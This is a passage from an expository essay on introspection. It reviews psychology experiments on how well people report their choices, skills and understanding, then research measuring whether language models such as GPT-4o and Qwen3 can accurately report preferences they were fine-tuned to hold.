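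People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, including those they said only afterwards that they had suspected. In the other cases, they explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, sometimes citing features that only this face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues found few differences between these explanations and those people gave for their real choices. This suggests that listeners cannot easily recognise confabulation by how vague or hesitant it sounds.

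Researchers call this effect choice blindness and have since found it in economic, political and moral decisions. Before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall and colleagues surveyed voters on issues that divided the two main coalitions. They secretly altered some of the answers to favour the other side, then asked the voters to explain them. The voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent of the voters accepted the resulting overall score (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Nearly half were then willing to consider voting for the other coalition.

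These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. But the experiments also test memory and trust. Someone who was handed the wrong photograph might have known why she chose the other one, then forgotten a face she had seen for a few seconds. A voter may assume that he misread the question, because few people expect a researcher to forge their answers. The effect probably also depends on how strong the preference is. If the neighbour told the woman that she had asked him to burn the parcels, she would surely notice. *People Confabulate with High Confidence When Their Decisions Are Supported by Weak Internal Variables* (2021) makes the same connection in its title, and contrasts choice blindness with evidence that people have reasonable access to what drives their decisions.

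### Predicting one's own satisfaction

People also misjudge how much they will like what they choose. In *Location, Location, Location* (2003), Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied university students assigned to dormitories by lottery. The students expected their dormitory to greatly affect their happiness, but those in desirable buildings were about as happy as those in undesirable ones. They had paid too much attention to obvious differences such as location, and too little to the social life they could expect in any of the buildings.

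Some of the errors psychologists have found in people's predictions of their feelings may come from the wording of the questions. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that when people are asked to predict how they will feel after an event, they take the question to be about their feelings towards that event. Researchers then compare the prediction with how happy they later say they are in general, when they may not be thinking about the event. In Levine's studies, people predicted more accurately when both questions were about the event. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this explanation and maintained that the errors are real.

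Even large errors in these predictions would not show that the students were wrong about what they wanted at the time. A student may know that she wants the dormitory by the river but be wrong about how happy living there will make her, which is an error in her world-model.

### Reporting the weights behind a hundred choices

Unlike these experiments, the five studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) directly measured whether people know how they weigh the considerations in front of them. The studies included 1,144 people in the United States. Of these, 723 made choices and then described how they had made them. The other 421 were observers, who tried to work out how somebody else had chosen.

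Each chooser decided 100 times between two options described in a table with nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. One of these studies gave everybody the same choices, and the other generated new ones for each person. In a third study the options were real films, and people had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it.

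Afterwards the choosers rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and reported how much they had used each one. Morris and colleagues compared these answers with the weights and methods that best explained each person's choices.

In the traditional model, a person multiplies an option's score on each attribute by the weight of that attribute and adds up the results, so the value of an option is

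V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first attribute, between 0 and 1, and w₁ is the weight, between −1 and 1. The model allows for mistakes with the same formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses. People who use a shortcut may judge by a single attribute, give equal importance to every attribute they consider, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The last shortcut can be combined with either of the others, which makes six possible methods, including the one without shortcuts.

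Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Her choice depends on her method as well as her weights:

| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 0.70 | 0.56 | A |
| Size alone | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 1.40 | B |
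| Which home is better on each attribute | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

A person choosing a home might weigh size and kitchen equally. If a researcher assumes full weighing, in which each feature can have a different weight, the researcher may estimate the wrong weights and then count the person's accurate report as an error. Morris and colleagues say that earlier studies assumed everyone used full weighing, but only about 40 per cent of people in their own data did. When they tested their procedure on simulated people, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of the simulated people.

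The researchers measured how well people knew their weights by correlating each person's nine reported weights with the nine estimated from their choices. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same choices | Homes, new choices | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
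| Share who judged by one attribute | about half | about half | 15% |
| Mean correlation without them | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who judged by a single attribute could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. About half of the people choosing homes did this, but excluding them lowers the mean correlations only slightly. A second measure, which pools weights across people, falls further, from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first study of homes. Including these people therefore made the group look more accurate, but the rest still knew a good deal about their weights.

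People might also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. Morris and colleagues tested this by recalculating the correlations using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The mean correlation was 0.71 and 0.80 in the two studies of homes, but only 0.42 for films. People choosing between films were evidently much better at identifying which attributes mattered than at saying how much each one mattered.

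They were also less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between a third and a half named their method correctly, compared with the one in six who would have by guessing.

Before publishing, Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. For the choice method, however, the scientists' average prediction of 36 per cent was almost exactly right.

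People's accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tried to predict each person's accuracy using tests of reasoning and attention, experience of choosing homes or films, and questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had, but none of these predicted it reliably. A person's claim to be introspective is therefore not a good reason to trust their account of their choices.

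### What the observers missed

People could have worked out their weights from memories of their choices, as Bem's theory suggests, or from common knowledge about what makes a home attractive. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with a chooser from the first study of homes or from the study of films. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices, pressed the same buttons, and answered the same questions about those choices. Only the observers earned more money for accurate answers.

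The choosers still did better than the observers. Their mean correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the correct method, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Accuracy up to the observers' level is not evidence of introspection, because anyone who watches a person repeatedly choose the larger home can guess that size matters to them.

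People who chose by a single attribute probably don't explain the gap. Their choices should be easier for an observer to work out than those of someone who weighs five attributes, so including them would tend to shrink the gap. The gap was also larger for films, where far fewer people judged by one attribute. A direct comparison that excluded these people and their observers would be better evidence, but the main analysis does not include one.

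The choosers may have had an advantage unrelated to introspection on these choices, such as remembering how they chose a home in the past or already thinking of themselves as people who hate small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and other respects did no better than those who did not. But two people of the same age and race can have very different ideas about themselves, so the second comparison is a weak test.

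The results count against the idea that people know their preferences only by watching what they do, but they don't settle which of the other accounts is right. A Monitoring Mechanism could have detected the choosers' preferences. A chooser might also have remembered thinking "that kitchen is awful" and inferred her preference from that inner speech, as Carruthers would expect. Or she might have answered the question about kitchens by considering how much a good one is worth, as Byrne would expect. All three would give her information that the observer lacked. Researchers have since adapted the experiment for language models, which they can train to have new preference weights, so that they know the right answers.

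### Causes and considerations

A shopper who tended to choose the right-hand stockings could still have reported perfectly how much weight she gave each attribute of the homes in Morris and colleagues' experiment. The researchers randomised which home appeared on which side, so a slight preference for one side would have added noise to her choices without making any attribute seem more important. They did not ask about position, and they would have excluded her data if she had chosen the same side more than 80 per cent of the time.

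The two sets of findings are therefore largely compatible. People can be good at reporting the considerations they weigh, as Morris and colleagues found, but bad at identifying causes they never considered, as Nisbett and Wilson found. Both can happen in a single decision. Morris and colleagues mention that subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, and suggest testing whether people can report the change. Someone might correctly report that size mattered more to her than usual without knowing that the layout of the table was the cause.

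Studies conflict on the more general claim that people know no more about their mental processes than a well-informed stranger. Nisbett and Bellows found that students were no better than observers at saying how details in a job applicant's file had affected them, but Morris and colleagues found that choosers were clearly better than observers. The later experiment is stronger evidence about individuals because it estimates each person's own weights from 100 choices, while the earlier one inferred effects from differences between groups. It does not show that people would do as well after a single judgement about a job applicant, when they have had no practice and may want to appear fair. Morris and colleagues also warn that people may not know, or may not admit, how social biases affect their choices.

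Someone who wants to learn a person's goals will probably get better answers by asking how much the person cared about each of several named considerations than by asking what caused a choice. They should still expect errors when an influence is embarrassing or when the person only weakly prefers one option. They also shouldn't expect the person to describe how the brain weighs the considerations, just as most people can't describe how they balance on a bicycle.

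Identifying the considerations behind a choice is a large part of explaining it. In their experiment, Morris and colleagues chose the nine attributes, described them, and told people how each option scored. The family of the woman with the parcels could similarly make up cases that varied the cousin's health, the gratitude of the letters and the opinion of relatives, and ask her how much each one mattered. But they might leave out her real reason, which could be that the walk to the post office gets her out of the house. They would also be telling her how healthy the cousin was in each case, which she normally has to infer from the letters. She could accurately report how much each consideration mattered and still be unable to say how she makes that inference.

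## How much of their world-model people can put into words

Psychologists call knowledge implicit if it guides what a person does but the person cannot report it, as when a woman can tell from a letter that her cousin is ill but cannot say how she can tell. Some psychologists think implicit knowledge underlies a wide range of skills, while others think people could report most of what seems implicit if researchers asked about it properly.

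### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run a sugar factory simulated on a computer. On each turn the player chose how many workers to hire and then saw how much sugar the factory had made. The players did not know that the computer worked out the amount with the equation

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + e

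Here Wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, Pₜ is this turn's output in thousands of tons, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous turn's output. Workers and output both run from 1 to 12, and the computer replaces any result outside this range with the nearest limit. The random term e raises or lowers output by 1 on about two thirds of turns.

The rule is short but hard to spot, because the same workforce can produce very different amounts of output. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just made 6,000. Leaving aside the random disturbance, output rises to 12,000 tons if the player hires 900 workers, then falls back to 6,000 if he hires 900 again.

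Berry and Broadbent had people run a simulated factory and then answer written questions about it. For example, people had to say what would happen if the workforce was 600, output was 6,000 tons, and the next workforce was 900. Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering the questions. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it helped them run the factory only if they also talked through their decisions as they played.

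Better players even tended to give worse answers. Nine of the ten correlations between how well people played and how well they answered were negative, averaging −0.31, although only one was statistically significant by itself. Broadbent and his colleagues concluded that people learn in two ways, one deliberate and reportable, the other passive and hard to report, and that the two can interfere with each other.

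Berry later helped to find a simpler explanation of the negative correlations. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) argues that good players soon reach the target and stay near it, so they see few of the 144 combinations of workforce and previous output. Bad players see more of them, which helps them answer questions drawn from the whole range. Among 38 students who played two rounds of 30 turns, those who hit the target more often in the second round had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). The students correctly answered 56 per cent of the questions about combinations they had met while playing and 39 per cent of the questions about other combinations.

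This explanation also has limits. In a second experiment, some players had to aim for a new target in each round. They saw more combinations than players with a fixed target but answered fewer questions correctly, perhaps because they had seen too many combinations to remember.

Players may also have relied on knowledge that the questionnaire did not cover. Five of the 38 students said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who hired exactly 900 workers on every turn, and these players hit the target on about 10 of 30 turns. The real students averaged about 8 in the first round and 9 in the second. A person could therefore do as well as most players without knowing that output depends on the previous turn's output. That person could describe the strategy exactly and still score low on the questionnaire.

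Buchner and colleagues explain the negative correlations but not the opposite effects of practice and instruction. Those effects show that someone can learn to run a system without becoming able to answer general questions about it, which limits what an interviewer can learn about the system from its operator. They do not show that the players had knowledge they could not express.

### Asking the right question

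David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two criteria in 1994 for deciding whether knowledge is implicit. Under the information criterion, researchers must ask about the information that controls the person's behaviour. Under the sensitivity criterion, they must do everything they reasonably can to bring out what the person knows, for example by asking in conditions close to those of the task. Shanks and St. John argued that no study had met both.

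The sugar factory questionnaire probably fails the information criterion, and so do some famous experiments on artificial grammars. In 1967 Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters generated by hidden rules. The people could then tell which new strings followed the rules, but they could not state the rules. But people can sort the strings fairly well just by noticing which letters often occur together. When Don Dulany and colleagues asked people in 1984 to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable, they could largely do so.

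A card game illustrates the sensitivity criterion. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to favour the two profitable decks before they could explain which decks were profitable. The researchers had asked broad questions about what the players knew. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the experiment in 2004 with detailed questions about each deck, players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. Newell and Shanks add that researchers should ask immediately, before people forget, and use reliable measures of awareness. They conclude that psychologists have exaggerated the role of unconscious influences in decisions.

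### Catching a ball

Catching a ball is a better test because researchers have a good theory of the information that people use. If somebody throws a ball at a woman's face from 8 metres away, her gaze rises the whole time she follows it, even though the ball goes up and then comes down.

A little geometry explains why. Let the ball leave the thrower's hand at her eye level, move towards her at a constant horizontal speed v, and reach her after T seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height above her eyes after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from her is v(T − t). The tangent of α, the angle of her gaze above the horizontal, is the height divided by the distance:

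tan α = gt / 2v

The factor (T − t) cancels, so the tangent of her gaze angle rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives, while the angle rises more and more slowly. If the flight takes one second, her gaze is 17 degrees above the horizontal after half a second and about 31.5 degrees at the end. If the ball will land in front of her, her gaze starts to fall before the ball lands, and if it will go over her head, her gaze rises faster and faster.

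A catcher can reach the ball without working out where it will land, by running so that her gaze keeps rising at a decreasing rate. If her gaze starts to drop, she runs forward faster, and if it starts to rise faster, she slows down or backs up. This strategy very closely fits films of people running to catch balls thrown straight towards them, and the pattern of gaze also holds with air resistance.

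Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they knew which way to move to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He worked it out on the spot, and was wrong about how catchers use it. Some of the others just credited experience. The rest said they looked for the highest point of the ball's flight, and would run forward if it was closer to the thrower and back if it was closer to them. But catchers set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point. Their gaze also keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes that point, so they have no way of noticing when it does.

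The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked them to imagine five different throws. Their descriptions of how their gaze would move scored only 28 per cent for a ball caught at eye level, but up to 98 per cent for the other throws. The students were about equally confident about every throw. Those who played for the university or region did no better on the eye-level catch than those who rarely played.

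In a third experiment, nine people caught real balls while concentrating on how their gaze moved. Immediately after each catch, they picked one of seven descriptions of that movement. Video showed that each person's gaze had risen throughout the catch they made closest to eye level, but only one person picked the right description for that catch. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, a small mistake, since the rise is slow by the end. The other two said their gaze had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

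Easier questions raised average accuracy for the eye-level catch from 28 per cent in the second experiment to 53 per cent after a real catch in the third, so Reed and colleagues accept that the sensitivity criterion matters. The sample of nine people was also small. But lack of confidence cannot explain why people gave wrong answers so confidently, and it is hard to think of a more direct way to ask them. Catchers might instead be tracking another quantity that varies with the angle of gaze, though Reed and colleagues reply that someone who consciously knew such a closely related quantity could easily work out from it what their gaze was doing.

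They think people answer by picturing the flight from the side, where the highest point is obvious, and assuming their gaze rises and falls with the ball. This happens to be right for a ball that drops short. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, the catchers gave a plausible theory about their own behavior, but they would have missed the ball if they had followed it.

In 2003, Peter McLeod and a colleague built a neural network that learned the same strategy without any words. It took in the changing angle of gaze and controlled how fast a simulated catcher ran. They kept and recombined the most successful versions, and after about 50 rounds the network caught balls as people do. Its connection weights implemented the rule, but the network contained no statement of it. Reed and colleagues suspect that people's knowledge takes the same form. Shanks and St. John had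 argued that knowledge should not count as implicit just because people can't report connection weights, so Reed and colleagues asked about gaze, which anyone can in principle notice.

Long experience with something does not guarantee an accurate idea of it. When people draw the water in a tilted glass, many forget that its surface stays horizontal. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders did worse at this than other people. Tenney and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 407 adults in Germany and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference, so experience serving drinks may neither help nor hurt much.

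Catching a ball uses only a small and rather unusual part of a world-model. The catcher needs to know whether she is on course to meet the ball, but not where or when she will meet it. People may be able to report more of the knowledge they use for slower tasks, such as planning a journey.

### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the standard account of what people can report while they work on a problem, first in a 1980 article and then in their book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can put into words whatever they are attending to at the time. Somebody multiplying 36 by 24, as in the experiments that Nichols and Stich cite, might say "36 times 4 is 144", then "36 times 20 is 720", and then "864". A researcher can use this record, called a verbal protocol, to work out which method the person used. But the person can't say how they remembered that 4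 times 6 is 24, because the answer came to mind without any steps to attend to.

Asking people to report their thinking can change it, and how much depends largely on what the researcher asks for. Ericsson and Simon found that people's thinking changes little when they say aloud thoughts that are already in words, and mainly slows down when they describe a mental image. Asking people to explain or justify what they are doing changes their thinking more, because they have to consider things they otherwise wouldn't have. A 2011 review of 94 studies by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people performed, but that having to explain themselves improved their performance. An explanation may therefore describe reasoning that people did only because they were asked to explain.

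Practice also reduces what people can report. A learner driver can describe each step of changing gear because she has to attend to it, but with experience she attends only to the road. On Ericsson and Simon's account, an ordinary catcher should have nothing useful to say about her gaze, because she is attending to the ball. The third catching experiment fits this account less well, because people were told to concentrate on their gaze and most still misdescribed it. Perhaps they could not concentrate on it while trying to catch a ball in about a second.

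### Experts who could not state their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to put human expertise into programs called expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford University, used several hundred rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion" to diagnose blood infections and recommend drugs. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, came to think that the field's main bottleneck was getting the rules out of the experts. In his experience, the experts were willing to share what they knew but could not put all of it into words.

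In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from examples of diseased plants with known diagnoses. On new cases, the pathologist's rules ranked the right diagnosis first 72 per cent of the time, and the program's rules did so 98 per cent of the time. The gap reflects both what the pathologist could not put into words and the difficulty of fitting his knowledge into an unfamiliar format.

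Experts also leave out things they could easily say. When William Clancey tried to teach medical students using the rules from MYCIN, a program that chose antibiotics, he found that the rules did not include the reasons behind them. One rule excluded tetracycline for young children, but the program contained nothing about the drug staining their developing teeth. Any doctor could have explained this, but MYCIN could choose a drug without the explanation.

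Better questions can recover some of what experts leave out. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care often suspect that a premature baby has an infection before laboratory tests confirm it. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them how, the nurses tended to cite intuition or experience. The researchers then took them through particular cases in detail, and the nurses named many specific signs, including some missing from the medical literature. Other nurses could learn from these signs, but they are weaker evidence of how the nurses had made their judgements, because a nurse who knows that a baby turned out to be infected may remember signs she did not use at the time.

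### Knowing less than one thinks

People who cannot explain how something works may not know how it works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people often think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. Participants first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies.

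People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Mills and Keil (2004) point out in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that people judge their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures much more accurately. Someone usually knows whether she can cook pasta, but she may wrongly think she understands how a zip works because she can see its parts and uses it every day.

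Part of the drop may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) notes that someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a person who rates her understanding of a zip highly may mean that she knows how to use one, in which case her rating is accurate. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also suggest that people may misunderstand what the first rating is about, in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011).

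The drop in ratings is also less specific than it first seemed. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device people had explained and for the others. Ratings often fall the second time anyway, so two further experiments included a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining something. Explaining one thing still lowered people's ratings of others. For example, people who had tried to explain how a zip works said they knew less about how snow forms. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing at one explanation makes people doubt their knowledge in general. If so, a lower rating for zips does not show that the person found a particular gap in her model of a zip.

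The basic effect is well supported, but a popular claim about its political consequences is not. An earlier study reported that people take more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered attempts to replicate this, all of which failed. Ready access to information may make the illusion worse, since people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that this will increase as people take more of their questions to AI systems.

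People can thus fail to explain something either because they can't describe a good method they use, like the catcher, or because they have no model of the mechanism, like the person with the zip. One can often tell which by asking for predictions instead of explanations. If someone can say what will happen to a zip when a tooth is missing, and why the same thing won't happen when the tab is missing, she has more of a model than her explanation suggested.

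### Latent variables without names

The woman may read a letter, become uneasy, and decide to put medicine in the next parcel instead of sweets. A variable in her world-model has changed, affecting both what she expects and what she does, but she may be unable to name it. It might be close to "ill" or "lonely", or it might be a mixture of things that usually occur together in her cousin's life and that nobody has a word for. In Wentworth's formula, she can calculate expected utility with a variable that has no name, but her family can ask her only about variables they have words for.

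None of the experiments above tested exactly this, because the players could see how much sugar the factory had made and the catchers could notice their own gaze. Still, if people misdescribe a signal they could observe, they are unlikely to do much better with one they infer from many signals at once. The nurses show that a person can name a latent variable, such as infection, without knowing how they infer it. So the woman may be able to say accurately whether her cousin seems ill, even if she can't explain how she can tell.

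If she has no name for the variable, her family could ask her to sort a pile of old letters by how much they worry her. If her sorting predicted the cousin's later hospital visits, they would have good evidence that she was tracking something real, but they still wouldn't know what it was. The letters that worried her most might also be the ones in which the cousin was short of money, and she might not be able to tell whether she had been worrying about the cousin's health or money.

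## What language models can report about their own preferences and tendencies

Researchers can check what a language model says about its preferences by training it to have a preference they picked in advance and then asking what it prefers, whereas a psychologist has to estimate a person's preferences from their choices. Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times in separate conversations, so that it cannot look back at its earlier answers.

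### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models how they would respond to a prompt, without letting them respond to it. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own behaviour, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The model predicting itself did better, although both had the same evidence, so it had privileged access to its own tendencies.

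A model could predict its own answers without examining itself. If asked whether the animal it would name in reply to a prompt begins with a vowel, it can come up with "otter" in its earlier layers and check the first letter in its later ones. A different model has different weights and might come up with "badger", so its prediction about the first model could be wrong. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call this self-simulation, and note that Binder and colleagues acknowledged the possibility. Singh and colleagues accept that a model which simulates itself has privileged access, but not that it represents its own states as such. A simulated answer is also of limited use to somebody trying to learn about the model, since they could usually just give it the original prompt.

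The 2026 paper *Me, Myself, and π* tests how well models predict their own behaviour without special training, using a set of tasks called Introspect-Bench. The models must answer without first reasoning in writing. For example, they predict a particular word of a reply they have not yet written, or recognise which of several similar questions led to one of their replies. The best model predicted the right word 60 per cent of the time. Overall, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

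In another task, a model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts what it will choose after reasoning step by step. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, so it can't have produced the predictions just by simulating its immediate answers. But telling a model that it is about to reason carefully may just make it read the dilemma more carefully. In the paper's analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, attention spread over more of the text when the model was asked for a prediction, which fits this explanation. The scoring method also heavily penalises confident errors, so a model could improve its score by hedging. The paper contains careless errors (it gives the number of models as ten on one page and eleven on another), and its result needs replication.

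### Describing a tendency

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked models about general tendencies instead of single answers. They fine-tuned some models on examples of risky choices and others on examples of cautious ones. The models could then report whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, although the examples contained only choices and no descriptions of the model.

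These models may not have introspected, even though they did not learn about themselves by reading a description. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on risky choices might separately teach a model to call itself risk-seeking. This is plausible because people who write about taking gambles often describe themselves as bold. The model's self-description would then be accurate, but it would not come from the model examining its own tendencies.

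"Risk-seeking" is a broad label, so a model can get it right by leaning slightly in one direction, which is much easier than guessing several precise numbers.

### A hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett and colleagues adapted the attribute weights that Morris and colleagues had measured in people. They invented 100 decision-makers, most named after familiar characters, and gave each one a type of decision. For example, Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each type of decision involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

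Random weights can lead to choices that nobody could predict from common sense. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area, 80 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else. Flat A scores 0.9 for area and 0.4 for ceiling height, and flat B scores 0.2 and 0.3. Flat A is then worth −36 + 32 = −4 and flat B is worth −8 + 24 = 16, so Macbeth picks flat B, even though it is smaller and has a lower ceiling.

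The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. The training data never included the weights behind these choices. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for every character and estimated the weights that best explained them. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models learned the preferences well, though not perfectly.

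Finally, the researchers asked each model to imagine that it was a character, such as Macbeth choosing between two flats, and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute without revealing its choice. They asked ten times for each character, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched those estimated from the models' choices.

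| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

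The original models had the same common sense as the fine-tuned models but had not been trained on the characters' choices, and their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights. The fine-tuned models must therefore have drawn on something they learned from the choices, rather than just guessing from common sense.

For the third row, the researchers gave the models the right weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Each character's weights were random, so learning Macbeth's could not help a model work out Thor's. The models had apparently got better at turning what they had already learned into numbers.

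The last two rows concern 100 new characters. The models had not been trained on these characters, so they had to rely on their own ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports helped here too, although it had covered only the artificial preferences. This matters because most of the preferences people want to know about in a model were not put there by an experimenter. But these correlations are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model that thinks most people like cheap, healthy cereal can use this assumption both to choose for Valjean and to answer questions about his tastes, and an outsider could do the same. Unlike Morris and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues did not measure how well outsiders did.

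For the same reason, these models are hard to compare with people. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the correlation of about 0.8 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. But observers who watched those people choose also did fairly well, and the people had not been trained to report accurately.

The preferences also belonged to fictional characters, and the model had instructions to make decisions on behalf of others. A model might treat "Macbeth dislikes large flats" as a fact about Macbeth, not about itself. Similarly, the woman could accurately describe which biscuits her cousin likes, and choose them for her, without revealing anything about her own tastes. The experiment shows that a model can describe something it learned only from examples, but not that it can describe its own goals equally well.

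An accurate report doesn't show how the model produced it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the choices may, as a side effect, have taught it to report the right weights. Singh and colleagues note that the model may retrieve a stored description instead of monitoring its decision. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the report depends on the preference.

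### Choices first, reports later

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. They kept the original weights fixed and trained adapters, small sets of additional weights attached to each layer. They never trained the models to report their preferences.

Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make the intended choices long before it learned to report accurately on how it made them. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices with a correlation of only about 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

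For a while, the model acted on preferences that it mostly failed to report. Its reports at this stage were much more accurate when it could reason in writing first, although Atkinson and colleagues tested this in only one training run. A model that reasons may be able to imagine some choices and work out the weights from them, as Bem thought people do with their attitudes. If so, its reports would be accurate because it had inferred the weights from imagined choices, rather than read them directly.

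More practice at choosing does not guarantee that a model will report its choices well. Qwen3 models of every size learned the choices about equally well, but in the first set of runs, only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers cannot fully explain. In some runs of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model, choices and reports improved together, but in others the reports stayed poor throughout.

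Atkinson and colleagues removed the Qwen3 model's adapter from more and more of the 64 layers to find where it stored the preferences, and watched where performance changed. The change came five or six layers earlier in the later, faithful version of the model than in the unfaithful version. They suggest that a model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, but that these can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A preference stored in a later layer could still influence the choice between A and B, but the model would not be able to describe it.

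When the researchers trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it could not report its preferences faithfully. Its reports became much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers never had this effect, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights.

### Checking a report without reading it

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce the choice should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested for this with 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair learned the preferences of the same new character from the same data, through a small adapter. One was built on the early, unfaithful version of the 32-billion-parameter model, and the other on the later, faithful version. Both chose well, but only the model built on the later version reported its preferences accurately.

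The researchers gradually turned each extra adapter up from off to on and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the model's output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of scores were, where 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions and 0 means there was no relation. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models, while in the unfaithful models reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49.

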